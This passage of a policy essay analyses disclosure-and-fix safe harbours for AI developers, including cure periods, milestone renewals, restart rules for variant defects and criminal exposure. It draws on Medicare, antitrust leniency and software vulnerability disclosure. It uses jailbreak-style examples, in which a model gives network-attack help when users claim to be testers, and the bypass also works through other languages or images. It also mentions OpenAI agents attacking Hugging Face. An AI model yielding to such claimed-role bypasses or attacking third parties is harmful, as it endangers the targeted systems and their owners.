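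The same Medicare rule suspends the deadline for returning the money when a provider asks for a longer repayment schedule. The suspension lasts until the agency rejects the request or the provider breaks the schedule's terms. This works well because the provider doesn't lose its protection if an official is slow to reply. A law for AI developers would also need to require D to apply some weeks before its period ends. Otherwise D could gain time by sending a hopeless request on day 59.

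Cartel leniency relies on competition between wrongdoers. The Antitrust Division does not prosecute the first company to confess if the company meets the division's conditions. A company that suspects it took part in a cartel but can't yet prove it may ask for a marker, which holds its place at the front of the queue. In at least one case, two companies asked for the same marker within an hour of each other. The division usually extends a marker readily for a few months, as long as the company is cooperating and producing evidence. If the company stalls, the division can take the marker away and offer it to another member of the cartel.

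The European Commission sets a deadline for each marker, typically less than a month, according to Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025). Under the leniency notice that Competition Policy International (2016) quotes, if the company supplies its evidence by the deadline, the Commission treats that evidence as having arrived on the day it granted the marker. D could use a similar procedure. If it filed a short notice on day 1 and completed its report on time, it would keep its place even if a whistleblower came forward on day 15. EPA already lets firms disclose potential violations while they work out whether a violation occurred.

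No rival is waiting to take D's place if D works slowly, so an AI regulator would need some other way to make it work promptly. Regulators can be generous with time in cartel and Medicare cases because a company that wants leniency must promptly end its part in the cartel, and a late Medicare repayment mainly costs the government the use of its money. But D's customers would go on using a defective model throughout every extension, so D should have to show more than a cartel member does to get one.

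### Three ways to handle a 300-day repair

To compare the options for D, we assume that an output filter removes most of the danger but leaves a risk that costs the public $100,000 a day on average.

Under four unconditional renewals, D files a short notice every 60 days and keeps its protection until day 300. D knows this from the start, so it can report without worrying about the deadline. The public carries the risk, at an expected cost of $30 million. A developer that could finish in 150 days would get the same 300, and might move its best engineers to its next product and take all 300 days. The delay would cost the public another $15 million, and the developer would pay no penalty.

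Renewals tied to milestones divide the risk. D's repair plan might have these dates:

- By day 60, D has found the cause and agreed with the regulator on tests for the repair.
- By day 120, it has rebuilt the training data.
- By day 180, a small trial model meets the agreed failure rate.
- By day 240, D has finished training the full model.
- By day 300, the full model has passed the tests and replaced the old one.

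If D stopped work on day 61, the regulator would find out on day 120, so the public would be exposed to an idle developer for about 60 days instead of 240. But D might work hard until day 180 and find that its trial model still fails. If the regulator then ends D's protection, D loses it through bad luck. If the milestones measure only effort, D can keep its protection through repeated failures while the public remains exposed. The regulator could end protection for a developer that hadn't done the promised work, but give one whose honest attempt failed a revised plan with tighter restrictions on its model.

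The third option is a fixed cap followed by suspension. With EPA's limit of 180 days, D would have to switch off its model for the last 120 days of the repair. This protects the public after day 180 and gives D a strong reason to hurry, because D carries nearly all the risk that the repair is hard, though customers who depend on the model carry some too. At $4.6 million of revenue a day, D would lose about $552 million in sales. The law would have to make the suspension compulsory, since a developer facing only a fine of $1 million a day would probably pay it and keep selling.

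But D can foresee this on day 0. In the earlier calculation, D faced a $100 million penalty and an $8 million repair. Even if the regulator waived the whole penalty, D would now report only if it put the chance of detection at about 85% or more, assuming it would face the same suspension if caught. If the regulator suspended only one function that brings in 2% of D's revenue, the suspension would cost about $11 million, and D would report at a 20% chance of detection.

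Milestones seem the best of the three for a repair as long as D's. A legislature could add a cap beyond the planned finish, perhaps at day 360, so that repeated revisions of the plan couldn't extend the cure period indefinitely. The next renewal would depend on D's progress and the regulator's permission, so D could not claim a new period just by filing another report.

### The case against discretion

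Renewals by permission give officials a lot of power over D. If D expects a 90% chance of approval each time, the decisions are independent, and a refusal would bring back the full $100 million penalty, D has only about a 66% chance of getting all four renewals. Reporting would then have an expected cost of $42.4 million, including the repair, compared with $21.6 million for staying silent. D would report only if it expected each renewal to succeed more than 96% of the time, so even a regulator that is nearly always reasonable could be too unpredictable for D to risk reporting.

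The other worry is favouritism. If thousands of firms asked for extensions, an unusually lenient decision would stand out, but with only five AI developers, nobody could tell whether D got 300 days because its defect was difficult to fix or because it had better contacts. The government might also use D's model and be reluctant to see it withdrawn. D's competitors would have reason to suspect favouritism even if the officials were honest.

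A single fixed term would remove both problems, but it would penalise developers whose repairs are hard. Under a strict 60-day limit, a developer that can fix its problem with a filter would meet the deadline, but one that has to retrain would miss it however hard it worked. D might then choose a filter that hides the defect over retraining that removes it. A fixed term of 300 days would avoid this, but would allow several months more than easy repairs need. McBrayer similarly complains that Medicare's 180 days is very short for an investigation that may have to go back six years.

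A legislature could instead set a fixed term for each kind of fix, such as 30 days for a change of settings, 90 for a filter and 300 for retraining. This would leave less to an official's judgement, but D would have a reason to claim that every defect required retraining, and someone would still have to decide whether that was true.

Fixed terms aren't completely certain either, because a legislature can let the right to cure expire. Colorado's SB 189, a 2026 AI bill, would give companies a chance to remedy violations before enforcement, but as drafted only until 1 January 2030, according to PYMNTS. One opponent of the expiry date argued in KUNC's *Colorado's AI compromise would drop requirement that companies explain how their technology* (2026) that companies should have a chance to fix a deficiency they might not have known about. If a clause with that expiry date covered D, D would have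 to start a 300-day repair by early March 2029 to finish in time.

Discretion is probably worth keeping for long repairs, but the regulator should have to follow written criteria when using it. The test in the health-privacy rule is how serious and extensive the failure is, while the Antitrust Division considers how well the company is cooperating. A regulator needs both kinds of test for D, because a developer with a difficult defect may have done nothing to fix it, and one that is working hard may still be taking far too long over an easy defect.

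Written criteria reduce uncertainty without removing it. When the Antitrust Division updated its leniency programme in 2022, it published answers to 82 frequently asked questions. Jonathan Kanter, then the head of the division, said there were "no unwritten rules", according to JD Supra's *DOJ Updates Antitrust Leniency FAQs*. The same article said the new answers might be stricter in some areas, including how promptly a company must report. The law firm Sheppard Mullin titled its briefing *Updates to DOJ Leniency Policy Further Complicate Decisions to Seek Antitrust Immunity*.

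The division's most useful protection for applicants may be a simpler one, the promise in the Justice Department's *Leniency Policy* to review each application under the version in force when the applicant received its marker. An AI regulator could promise D the same, so that a new administration couldn't tighten the terms on day 200. It could also make any refusal apply only from the date of the refusal. D would then owe nothing for the days already covered, and would lose less if the regulator refused a later renewal.

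The regulator could help prevent favouritism by publishing the length of each extension, the milestones and its reasons for granting or refusing more time. Competitors could then ask for the same treatment, and after a few cases D's lawyers could make a reasonable guess at the outcome. Until D had repaired the defect, the regulator would have to leave out anything that showed people how to exploit it.

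Finally, someone other than D should check whether D has met its milestones. California may soon have suitable verifiers. Governor Newsom has signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessments of AI systems (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The state must certify the first verifiers by January 2028. BSA, a software industry group, opposed the bill partly because it thought the bill did too little to ensure that verifiers would be competent and credible.

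The cost of progress checks and the verifier's independence could both be problems. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. D could easily afford four progress checks at that price, which would come to $1.6 million before staff costs. But a verifier that relied on D for free computing might hesitate to report that D had missed a milestone. D could instead pay a fixed fee to the regulator, which would choose the verifier and buy the computing.

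## Whether a second report restarts the clock

D could also try to gain time by filing another report. In the earlier example, D was on day 55 of a 60-day cure period when it found another prompt that made the model misbehave.

If every report restarts the clock, D could restart it indefinitely, because testers who know a model's weakness can usually find another prompt that exploits it, perhaps within a day. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day, each new period would save D up to $60 million.

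If no report ever brings more time, D may do better by keeping quiet. Suppose the fault D found on day 55 is unrelated to the original defect and takes 40 days to repair. D has cover for five of those days and could owe $35 million for the other 35. If D instead repairs the fault without reporting it, and the chance of anyone finding out is 5%, its expected penalty is 5% of $40 million, or $2 million. A cautious manager might even stop all testing until the original repair is finished, so that there is nothing to record.

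### How security researchers set deadlines

Security researchers have had to answer the same question. A researcher who finds a flaw in a company's software usually tells the company, or vendor, privately and sets a date for publishing the details. The vendor has until then to release a repair, or patch.

CERT/CC (2000), a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps that limit. The centre thinks 45 days is already hard for a large organisation and a shorter limit wouldn't realistically help. But it found that when nobody disclosed flaws responsibly, researchers often felt they had to publish on their own to force vendors to act. It will publish sooner if attackers are already using a flaw, and later if the repair requires changes to a technical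 standard or the core of an operating system.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives vendors longer. Its researchers had previously let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade. According to Google Project Zero (2019), many repairs then took over six months, and vendors never made some of them. The team therefore set a limit of 90 days. In 2015 it added a 14-day grace period for vendors that could promise a patch by day 104, partly because one vendor's monthly update was due two days after a deadline.

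Until 2020, Google's Project Zero had no consistent rule for patches that only partly worked. Its researchers sometimes filed the remaining problem as a new flaw, which effectively reset the vendor's clock (Sophos, *Google's Project Zero highlights patch quality with policy tweak*). A vendor could therefore get another 90 days by releasing a bad patch. Willis (2020) announced that the team would add incomplete fixes to the existing report without setting a new deadline. He complained that vendors were "papering over the cracks" instead of dealing with root causes, and worried that the team's pressure for speed might make this worse.

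The 2021 policy (Willis, 2021) applied the same rule to variants of a flaw that the team had already reported. Since the earlier report might already be public, a vendor could have no private time to repair a variant. The policy was more generous to vendors that patched on time, giving their users 30 days to install the patch before the team published the details. In 2020 the team had hoped that vendors would patch early to leave users more time, but repair times didn't change much. In 2025 the team added an early public notice, which names the vendor and product within about a week of the report but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025).

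The team replaced most of these rules in November 2026. Silvanovich (2026) announced the new policy in *Policy and Disclosure*. The team now publishes every flaw 90 days after reporting it, fixed or not, with a few exceptions such as flaws that attackers are already using. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. The policy drops the grace period, the 30 days for installing patches and the rule on variants. Silvanovich says AI helps attackers find the same flaws sooner and lets them work out how to exploit a flaw almost as soon as they see the patch. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate with vendors over whether each one is fixed.

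Silvanovich doesn't explain how the team will now set the deadline for a variant. Read literally, the new policy gives every reported flaw, including a variant, its own clock. This would not bring back the old loophole, because the team would still publish the original flaw on its original date. A safe harbour could work the same way. D's day-55 fault would get a new clock, while the clock for its original defect would still run out on day 60.

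The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, takes a middle course. It normally allows 120 days. For a flaw that results from a faulty patch, Gorenc (2022), in *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches*, announced a new but shorter clock:

- 30 days for most critical flaws that attackers are exploiting or probably soon will
- 60 days for critical and high-severity flaws where the original patch offers some protection
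- 90 days for less severe flaws that nobody expects attackers to exploit soon

Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* still contains these limits. The organisation adopted them because it thought patches were getting worse. One of its managers told Hurley (2022) that 10% to 20% of the flaws it bought came from faulty or incomplete patches. Bad patches also make more work for customers, who have to install both the patch and its replacement.

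### What vendors did under the deadlines

Vendors have mostly met Google Project Zero's deadlines. Of the 1,927 flaws the team counted between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period. The team published the remaining 60 without a patch. It also reports that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years. The deadlines probably helped, though companies may have had other reasons to speed up.

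The figures don't isolate the effect of the 2020 rule on incomplete repairs, but they do show that about one repair in eight arrived during the grace period, which vendors are now losing. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists repair times for 57 flaws that the team reported in 2026. The median was 42 days. Twenty-one repairs took more than 60 days and 38 took more than 30, so at that speed vendors would miss the 2028 deadline for two-thirds of these flaws. The true median may be longer, since unfixed flaws have no repair time to count.

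A deadline is also less credible when the organisation that set it has too many cases. By 2 November 2026, the AI developer Anthropic had used its models to find and report 5,087 flaws in open-source software, but it knew of patches for only 629. Some of the reports were recent, and some may be false alarms. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that from January 2027 the deadline would fall from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. But Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet published some serious flaws whose 90 days had passed, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

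Some people doubt that shorter deadlines will help. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects the people who maintain the software to eventually burn out and give up. Vendors raised a similar objection with Project Zero, warning that some companies might stop trying to meet a deadline they had no chance of meeting, and that others might repair the flaws the team reported before more serious ones. D could react the same way to five days of cover for a 40-day repair.

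### Where the comparison with D breaks down

In vulnerability disclosure, an outsider starts the clock, so a vendor can't gain more time by filing a report. Before 2020, it could gain more time only by releasing a bad patch. D files its own reports and decides when to file them and how to describe the fault, so it has much more room to exploit a restart than any vendor had.

But Project Zero loses no information under a strict rule, because the team already knows about the flaw. A regulator that refused all restarts would stop hearing about some faults, which is the main reason not to copy the 2020 rule unchanged.

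The threats also differ. A researcher can publish without proving anything to a court, and publication takes effect immediately. A regulator has to establish a violation and may have to defend the penalty on appeal, so D can hope to negotiate. But the regulator can enforce the deadline on day 60 without helping attackers, because only D pays the penalty.

An AI regulator should be wary of also threatening to publish unfixed flaws. Google Project Zero argued that publishing a few unfixed flaws did little harm, because attackers typically needed substantial further work to turn a report into a reliable attack. That argument is weaker for many AI flaws. If a particular prompt bypasses the safeguards on D's model, anyone who reads the report can paste that prompt into the model.

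D's repair, a 150-day retraining, is also slower than most patches. It is more like the repairs for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws for which Project Zero made an exception and allowed 216 days.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is closer to D's position in one respect, because the manufacturer has to report vulnerabilities itself. HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* indicates that this duty could apply 21 months after the Act entered into force in December 2024, which would be September 2026. A firm under such a duty has to report a further flaw whether or not it gets more time to fix it. A legislature that combined a reporting duty with a safe harbour could therefore be stricter about restarting the clock, though a reporting duty cannot cover flaws that the firm deliberately avoided finding.

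One argument from software does apply to D. Anthropic shortened its deadlines partly because, if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. If outsiders use AI to test D's model, D will not be able to keep its flaws secret for as long. If that raised the chance of discovery from 5% to 20%, the expected cost of a quiet repair in the example above would rise from $2 million to $8 million.

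### Five rules on the same facts

We can compare the possible rules by applying them to an honest developer, D, and a dishonest one, S. D reports its original defect on day 0, finds the unrelated fault on day 55 and repairs that fault by day 95. S also reports a defect on day 0 but does not intend to repair it. Whenever its cover is about to end, S reports another variant of the same defect. The maximum penalty is $1 million a day, and neither developer has an extension.

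| Rule | Cover for D's day-55 fault ends | Most that D could owe for that fault | Cover for S's defect ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full restart | Day 115 | Nothing | Never, if S keeps reporting |
| No restart | Day 60 | $35 million | Day 60 |
| One clock per root cause | Day 115 | Nothing | Day 60 |
| One clock per root cause, with an overall cap at day 120 | Day 115 | Nothing | Day 60 |
| Restart only with the regulator's consent | Day 115 with consent, day 60 without | Nothing with consent, $35 million without | Day 60, unless the regulator consents |

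The advantage of a full restart is that D has no reason to hide anything. The regulator would probably get a very complete list of the model's faults, and nobody would have to argue about whether two of them were the same. But the regulator could not make S repair any of them.

Refusing all restarts is just as simple to administer and deals with S completely. It fails with D, which would rather repair its day-55 fault quietly than report it. D might also report every possible fault on day 0, including those it only suspected, to secure the full 60 days for each.

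With one clock per root cause, D gets a full period for its unrelated fault and S gets no new period for its variants. This fits the facts best, but somebody has to decide what caused each failure. It also does little about a model with many separate faults. Suppose a developer releases a badly tested model, finds an unrelated fault every 50 days and takes 60 days to repair each one. The model would always have at least one known fault, and the developer would never owe a penalty.

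An overall cap limits that. In the table, all cover for the model ends 120 days after the first report, whatever the developer has found since. A cap also reduces the effect of mistakes about causes. If S persuaded the regulator that one of its variants was a new defect, it would gain at most 60 days. This matters more as the number of reports grows. Project Zero still plans to track whether vendors have fixed each flaw, but its publication dates no longer depend on whether they have, partly because agreeing with vendors on that question was becoming unmanageable.

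But the cap moves D's original problem from day 55 to day 115, when a newly found fault again gets only five days of protection. One solution is to let D keep its protection after day 120 for as long as it keeps the affected function switched off. California's abandoned 2024 clause had a similar condition. If the function brings in 2% of D's $4.6 million in daily revenue, switching it off for 35 days costs about $3.2 million. D would then report a fault found on day 115 if it put the chance of discovery above about 8%, ignoring its other costs.

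The cap also needs an end date, or D would have no ordinary cover for a fault it found two years later. The law could reset the cap once the model had gone 90 days without an open report, but D would then have a reason to delay reporting anything it found on day 85. EPA's bar on repeat violations creates the same incentive over a much longer period. A shorter interval reduces the incentive to delay but lets S start again sooner, and this trade-off seems unavoidable.

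A 120-day cap should limit only the time a developer gains by filing reports. The regulator could then still extend the deadline for a difficult repair, such as one that takes 300 days.

Under a consent rule, an official can tell D from S by looking at their work, but D has to predict the decision, as it does with extensions by permission. If D expects a 90% chance of consent, reporting carries an expected penalty of 10% of $35 million, or $3.5 million, compared with $2 million for a quiet repair. D would report only if it put the chance of consent above about 94%. The regulator would also have just five days to answer before D's original cover ran out. Consent probably works better for unusual cases than as the general rule.

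One clock per root cause, with a cap, therefore seems the best of the five options. The regulator should also be able to end the protection early. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* lists reasons for publishing a flaw ahead of schedule, including evidence that attackers are using it and a vendor that isn't acting in good faith. S would lose its protection on the second ground once someone noticed that it had done no work.

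### Three tests for the same defect

Suppose D reported on day 0 that one of its models gives instructions for breaking into a company's network if the user claims to be a security tester. D's safety framework requires the model to refuse such requests. The law could compare a later report with this one in three ways.

A symptom test checks whether the later report describes the same visible failure as the original. Anyone can apply it without knowing how the model works, but the result depends on how broadly D worded the original report. Suppose a user later gets help with a network attack by claiming to be a teacher. This is a new defect if D wrote "the model helps users who claim to be security testers", but an old one if D wrote "the model can be talked into helping with network attacks".

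Under a root-cause test, the regulator decides whether both failures have the same underlying cause. A programmer can often find the faulty lines of code in ordinary software, but D may never learn exactly why its model complies with a particular request. It may be more practical for the regulator to ask whether a complete repair of the original defect would also have removed the later failure. D can check this by trying the later prompt many times on the repaired model. This check can make unrelated failures look connected, because retraining may remove an unrelated fault by accident, and a filter that blocks a whole subject will stop nearly every failure connected with it.

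Under a requirement test, two failures are the same defect if they break the same rule. This test is the easiest to apply and the broadest. If D's framework has one sentence about cyberattacks, every failure that involves cyberattacks is the same defect. But D writes the framework and could divide that sentence into 20 narrow promises, each with its own clock.

The table applies the three tests to five later reports.

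| Later report | Symptom | Root cause | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user claims to be a teacher instead of a security tester | New on a narrow reading | Usually the same | Same |
| D's patch works in English but not in Portuguese | New on a narrow reading | Usually the same | Same |
| D's next model has the old fault | Same | Usually the same | Same |
| The retrained model refuses the request but reveals private data | New | New | New |
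| An outsider shows that the request works when written in a picture | New on a narrow reading | Unknown until D investigates | Same |

No single test is good enough, so a regulator could start with the requirement test and presume that two failures of the same rule are the same defect. D could then rebut the presumption by showing that the failures have different causes. Putting that burden on D makes sense because D has the model's weights and training records and the regulator doesn't.

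D may not be able to prove anything on day 55, because the repaired model it would test with the later prompt may not exist yet. The regulator could continue D's cover while it considers the evidence, as Medicare does with requests for longer repayment schedules, but never past the overall cap. If the regulator decided against D, the cover should end on the date of the decision. Otherwise D would have to guess on day 55 whether a penalty was already accruing.

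The answer should also decide how many penalties D faces. If a variant counts as the same defect for the clock, it should count as the same violation for the fine. Reporting the variant would then give D no extra time, but it would not double the penalty either. Without this rule, D would have good reason not to write down the 500 other prompts its testers found, though its engineers need that list to make a thorough repair.

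### The hard cases

A reworded attack should not give the developer more time. There are practically unlimited ways to phrase a request, and a repair that stops only one of them achieves little. Project Zero's former rule on variants had the same effect for software. The exception would be a rewording that exploits a quite different flaw, such as one in how the model handles very long conversations.

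The Portuguese case is harder because D did repair something. If D trained the model to refuse only in English, its repair is incomplete, and it would get no new deadline under Project Zero's 2020 rule. But D may have carefully tested ten languages and missed the eleventh. The Zero Day Initiative's shorter clocks seem fairer here. They run for a quarter, half or three-quarters of its normal period, which for D would mean 15, 30 or 45 days.

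A legislature would have to stop D from collecting these shorter periods one after another, which it could do by making each new period half as long as the one before. D would get 60 days for the original repair, 30 if that failed, then 15, and so on. However many patches failed, the total would never reach 120 days. D would also know from the start that a careless patch would leave it less time for the next one.

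If D's next model has the same fault, whether the clock restarts should depend more on what D knew at launch than on the version number. A carmaker that has reported a defect can't sell new cars with that defect, and D likewise shouldn't get a fresh 60 days for releasing a model it knows is faulty. But D could also fix the fault in one model and unknowingly lose the fix when it trains the next. A new clock would then be reasonable, provided D had tested the new model for the fault before release and the model had passed. This condition would give developers a good reason to keep and rerun their old tests.

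To apply these rules, the regulator has to know exactly which model each report concerns. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents in *FLARE-AI*. Developers told them that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location, but most of the systems collected only the model's name or left the other details to an open-ended box. A regulator that copied those forms might be unable to tell whether two reports about D concerned the same version.

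A fault that the repair causes should normally get its own clock. Google Project Zero mentions several cases in which a vendor's initial patch was incomplete or introduced another flaw, so this will happen to careful developers too. Without protection for side effects, D might choose the most timid repair or avoid checking what else had changed. D may want to go back to the old model while it fixes the leak of private data, but doing so should not restart the clock for the original defect. If that clock has run out, D would have to restrict the old model or pay the penalty.

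Under terms like EPA's, D would earn no reduction for a new defect that an outsider had already reported. D would therefore argue that the attack using a picture is part of the defect it reported on day 0, so that its existing cover applies until day 60. When its own testers find a fault, D would instead argue that it is a new defect with a new clock. The regulator can use these opposing incentives by holding D to the description in its original report. A broad description would protect D against outsiders' reports but leave it fewer chances of a new clock, so D would have less to gain from wording it tactically.

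An outsider's report may also take a long time to reach D. Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers didn't know where to report AI flaws, and that the organisations receiving reports didn't share them with others by default. Some flaws affect many developers' models, so a researcher might tell one of D's competitors about the picture attack and never contact D. If the competitor then reported it to the regulator, D could lose its protection for a fault it had never heard of. The law could avoid this by giving D a few days to file its own report after the regulator passes on the warning.

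## How criminal exposure can discourage reporting

So far D has mostly risked money. If a law also makes some of D's conduct a crime, the people who decide whether to report could go to prison because of what the report contains, and a smaller fine for the company would not protect them.

### Creating, hiding and continuing

A criminal law could punish D for creating the defect, for hiding it, or for continuing to run the model after learning of it. These offences give D conflicting incentives about whether to report.

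Penalties for hiding a defect encourage reporting, because D can avoid them by reporting it. In the earlier example, with a $100 million penalty and a 20% chance of detection, D would report if the penalties and other costs of doing so were no more than $13.6 million. If a court would add $50 million for concealment whenever the government found a hidden defect, silence would cost D another $10 million on average, raising that limit to $23.6 million.

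A penalty for creating the defect discourages reporting unless the safe harbour covers it. If the extra $50 million penalty were for the defect itself, it would still add $10 million to the expected cost of silence, but the full $50 million to the cost of reporting. A legislature may want such a penalty anyway, because it gives D a reason to test the model properly before release.

A penalty for continuing is the hardest of the three to combine with a disclose-and-fix safe harbour, because D will normally keep some version of the model running during the cure period. Whether that is a crime will usually depend on what D knew, which D's own report shows.

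Juries in two well-known US cases convicted executives of hiding problems. In November 2023, a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted Simon Chu and Charley Loh, who sold Gree dehumidifiers in the United States, of failing to report that the machines were defective and could catch fire. A judge sentenced each to more than three years in prison. A year earlier, a jury in San Francisco had convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, over a 2016 breach in which hackers copied data on about 57 million users and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign non-disclosure agreements while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company's security after an earlier breach. The jury found that Sullivan had obstructed the Commission and concealed a felony. He received three years' probation.

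Neither jury had to decide whether it was a crime to sell a bad dehumidifier or to protect a database badly. Penalties for hiding a problem encourage executives to report it before the deadline but discourage them from reporting it afterwards, when the product may be just as dangerous. Once Chu and Loh had missed the deadline, for example, telling the regulator meant admitting that they had missed it.

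### A second chance in US vehicle law

Congress added a criminal offence to US vehicle law in 2000, partly because it was concerned that manufacturers had told NHTSA too little about possible defects. According to the statute on govinfo, a person commits the offence by breaking the general federal law against false statements and concealment in the reports that NHTSA requires. The person must specifically intend to mislead the government about a safety defect that has already caused death or serious injury. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

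According to FindLaw, the safe harbour has two conditions. The person must not have known, when they broke the law, that doing so would result in an accident causing death or serious injury. They must also correct the false report, or file the missing one, so that NHTSA receives the correction within 30 calendar days. The correction must list each false or missing report and supply the correct information. For a company, the employee who filed the false report, or should have filed the missing one, should ordinarily sign the correction.

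The 30 days run from the date of the false report, or from the date the missing report was due. A tyre industry association wanted the period to start on discovery, as EPA's does, because a firm might take weeks or months to notice a mistake. NHTSA refused. EPA fines firms for violations they may not know about, but an honest mistake is not a crime under this provision. The offence covers only people who acted knowingly and willfully, who therefore have no violation to discover.

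That reasoning works for a person but less well for a company. Suppose an AI law copied the provision, and a manager at D deliberately left a bad test result out of a report on day 10. The manager would have until day 40 to correct it. If D's new head of safety found the omission on day 100, D would have only just discovered it, in the ordinary sense, but the safe harbour would have closed two months earlier. D could still face charges for what its former manager did.

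NHTSA originally allowed 21 days. Parts manufacturers asked for at least 30, because a small firm might need time to consult lawyers about "admitting a felony violation". The agency thought 21 days would normally be enough, but agreed to 30. It wanted a period short enough to create urgency, but not so short that it discouraged people from coming forward.

After day 30, the clause may discourage disclosure. A manager who decides to disclose on day 31 gets no protection, and the correction would be a signed confession. A gentler rule might reduce the maximum sentence for late corrections, with the reduction shrinking over time, so that managers would always gain something by correcting the record.

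Even a timely correction leaves some risk, because the safe harbour covers only the special vehicle offence. NHTSA's rule gives no protection from the general law against false statements, which carries up to five years in prison. The person who signs the correction admits in writing to conduct that prosecutors could still charge under that law. Prosecutors would probably be reluctant to charge someone who had just used a safe harbour that Congress created, but the signer's lawyer could not promise that they wouldn't.

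There is also probably no record of how well the clause works, because NHTSA did not expect prosecutors to invoke the offence often. For D, the clause's main limitation is that it forgives only a false or missing report, so it doesn't protect a company that reported honestly and then failed to finish its repair.

### Why an executive might not sign

The argument that criminal exposure discourages reporting has three premises: a report proves what the company knew, the people who decide whether to file it personally risk prosecution, and a failure to report often goes undetected. If all three are true, companies will report less. They will also look less for defects, since they don't have to decide whether to report a defect they haven't found.

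The best objection to the claim about proof is that D's own files already show what it knew. The employee who found the failure probably wrote to a colleague about it, and the test logs are dated. Suppose there is a 20% chance that investigators look into D at all, and an 80% chance that they could then prove its knowledge from such records. If D stays silent, there is a 16% chance that the government can prove what it knew. Perfect records would raise that only to 20%, while a report would raise it to nearly 100%. So the report may add little as evidence, and it endangers D mainly by alerting investigators to the failure. It also has some value as a defence, because a company that reported promptly is hard to accuse of concealment.

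Criminal charges threaten executives personally because a company can pay their legal bills but can't serve their sentences. However, staying silent can also lead to charges, as it did for Sullivan, Chu and Loh. Suppose the executive who would sign D's report thinks she has a 5% chance of being charged if she signs. If she stays silent, there is a 20% chance that the government finds the defect, and a 25% chance that it then charges her with hiding it. Her overall risk from silence is also 5%, so she has no personal reason to prefer either course. If prosecutors charged half of those whose hidden defects were found, her risk from silence would rise to 10%, and she would sign. If the law also made it a crime to keep running the model after a failed repair, and that raised her risk from signing to 15%, she would stay silent.

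Under the Justice Department's March 2026 policy on companies that report themselves, the executive's interests can conflict with her company's. Full cooperation includes telling prosecutors what the company knows about the people involved, and the policy gives those people no protection of their own. D's board might gain a great deal from a report that could send its head of engineering to prison. The board can partly address this conflict by letting somebody who had no part in building or launching the model decide whether to report.

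Whistleblowers are the best reason to doubt that staying silent is safe. Suppose each person at D who knows of the defect has a 3% chance of telling the authorities within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person tells is then about 26% if ten people know and about 60% if 30 do. Some AI employees are willing to disagree with their industry in public. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report, names an OpenAI researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill.

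By the same arithmetic, a company that wants to stay silent has a reason to tell fewer people. If only three people know, the risk is only about 9%, but three engineers will probably take much longer to repair the model than 30 would. So whistleblower protection can make a hidden defect last longer, though it may still be worth having because it makes hiding a defect less attractive.

Whether D would also look less depends on the state of mind that prosecutors have to prove.

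| What prosecutors must prove about D | Does it help D not to test? |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about its state of mind | No, because D is guilty either way |
| That D should have known of the defect | Probably not, because failing to test may be the fault |
| That D knowingly disregarded a serious risk | Yes, if nothing had warned D of the risk |
| That D knew of the defect | Yes, unless D suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it |

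A legislature might choose one of the last two standards because it seems fairer to punish only people who knew what they were doing. But these are also the ones under which a test result can turn a lawful launch into a crime. D has other reasons to test, since customers will complain about a bad model and may leave, but those reasons are weakest for rare, dangerous failures that ordinary customers never see. Requiring certain tests by law would help, because D could no longer choose not to know the results.

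Criminal exposure may not always discourage reporting, because fear of being caught can outweigh fear of confessing. Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose environmental violations after a recent enforcement action. An executive may still react differently to the prospect of prison.

### When D misses day 60

Suppose D reports its defect on day 0 and has a 60-day cure period with no extension, but retraining takes 150 days. A rival, R, finds the same defect in its own model on the same day, also takes 150 days to retrain, and tells nobody. Both keep their models running throughout. The maximum penalty is $1 million a day.

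D could owe $90 million for the days after its cover ended, all of which the government knows about. R could owe $150 million, but if there is only a 20% chance that anyone finds out, its expected penalty is $30 million, a third of D's. With these figures, reporting would have been the better choice for D only if the chance of detection was above 60%.

Criminal liability can discourage reporting in the same way. If knowingly operating a defective model is a crime, R commits it for 150 days and D for at most 90. But R's managers can be convicted only if someone discovers that R's model had a defect and that R knew about it. D has already reported both facts to the government in a disclosure signed by an executive, so prosecutors need only show that D's model was still running on day 61.

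A prosecutor would probably not charge D. D reported at once, sent progress updates and missed a deadline, so it is a less attractive target than a company that hid the same defect for five months, and a jury might well acquit D. D could also have asked for an extension. But D's lawyers must advise it on day 0, when nobody knows who will run the prosecutor's office on day 61 or whether the model will have hurt anyone by then. If a user dies on day 80, D's report will probably be the most important document in the case.

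A regulator can't solve this by promising never to prosecute a company that reported. A dishonest developer could then file a report, leave the model unfixed, and ignore the day-60 deadline.

### Protecting people who report and then fail

The table compares four remedies for an honest D that has missed day 60.

| Remedy | What changes for D | What it leaves unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cover for individuals | Prosecutors can't charge the staff who reported in good faith | A guilty executive might report to protect herself |
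| Limits on using the report | Prosecutors must prove D's knowledge from other evidence | The government still knows where to look |
| A safe way to shut down | D commits no crime if it switches off the faulty function by day 60 | D loses the revenue, and some customers lose a service they need |
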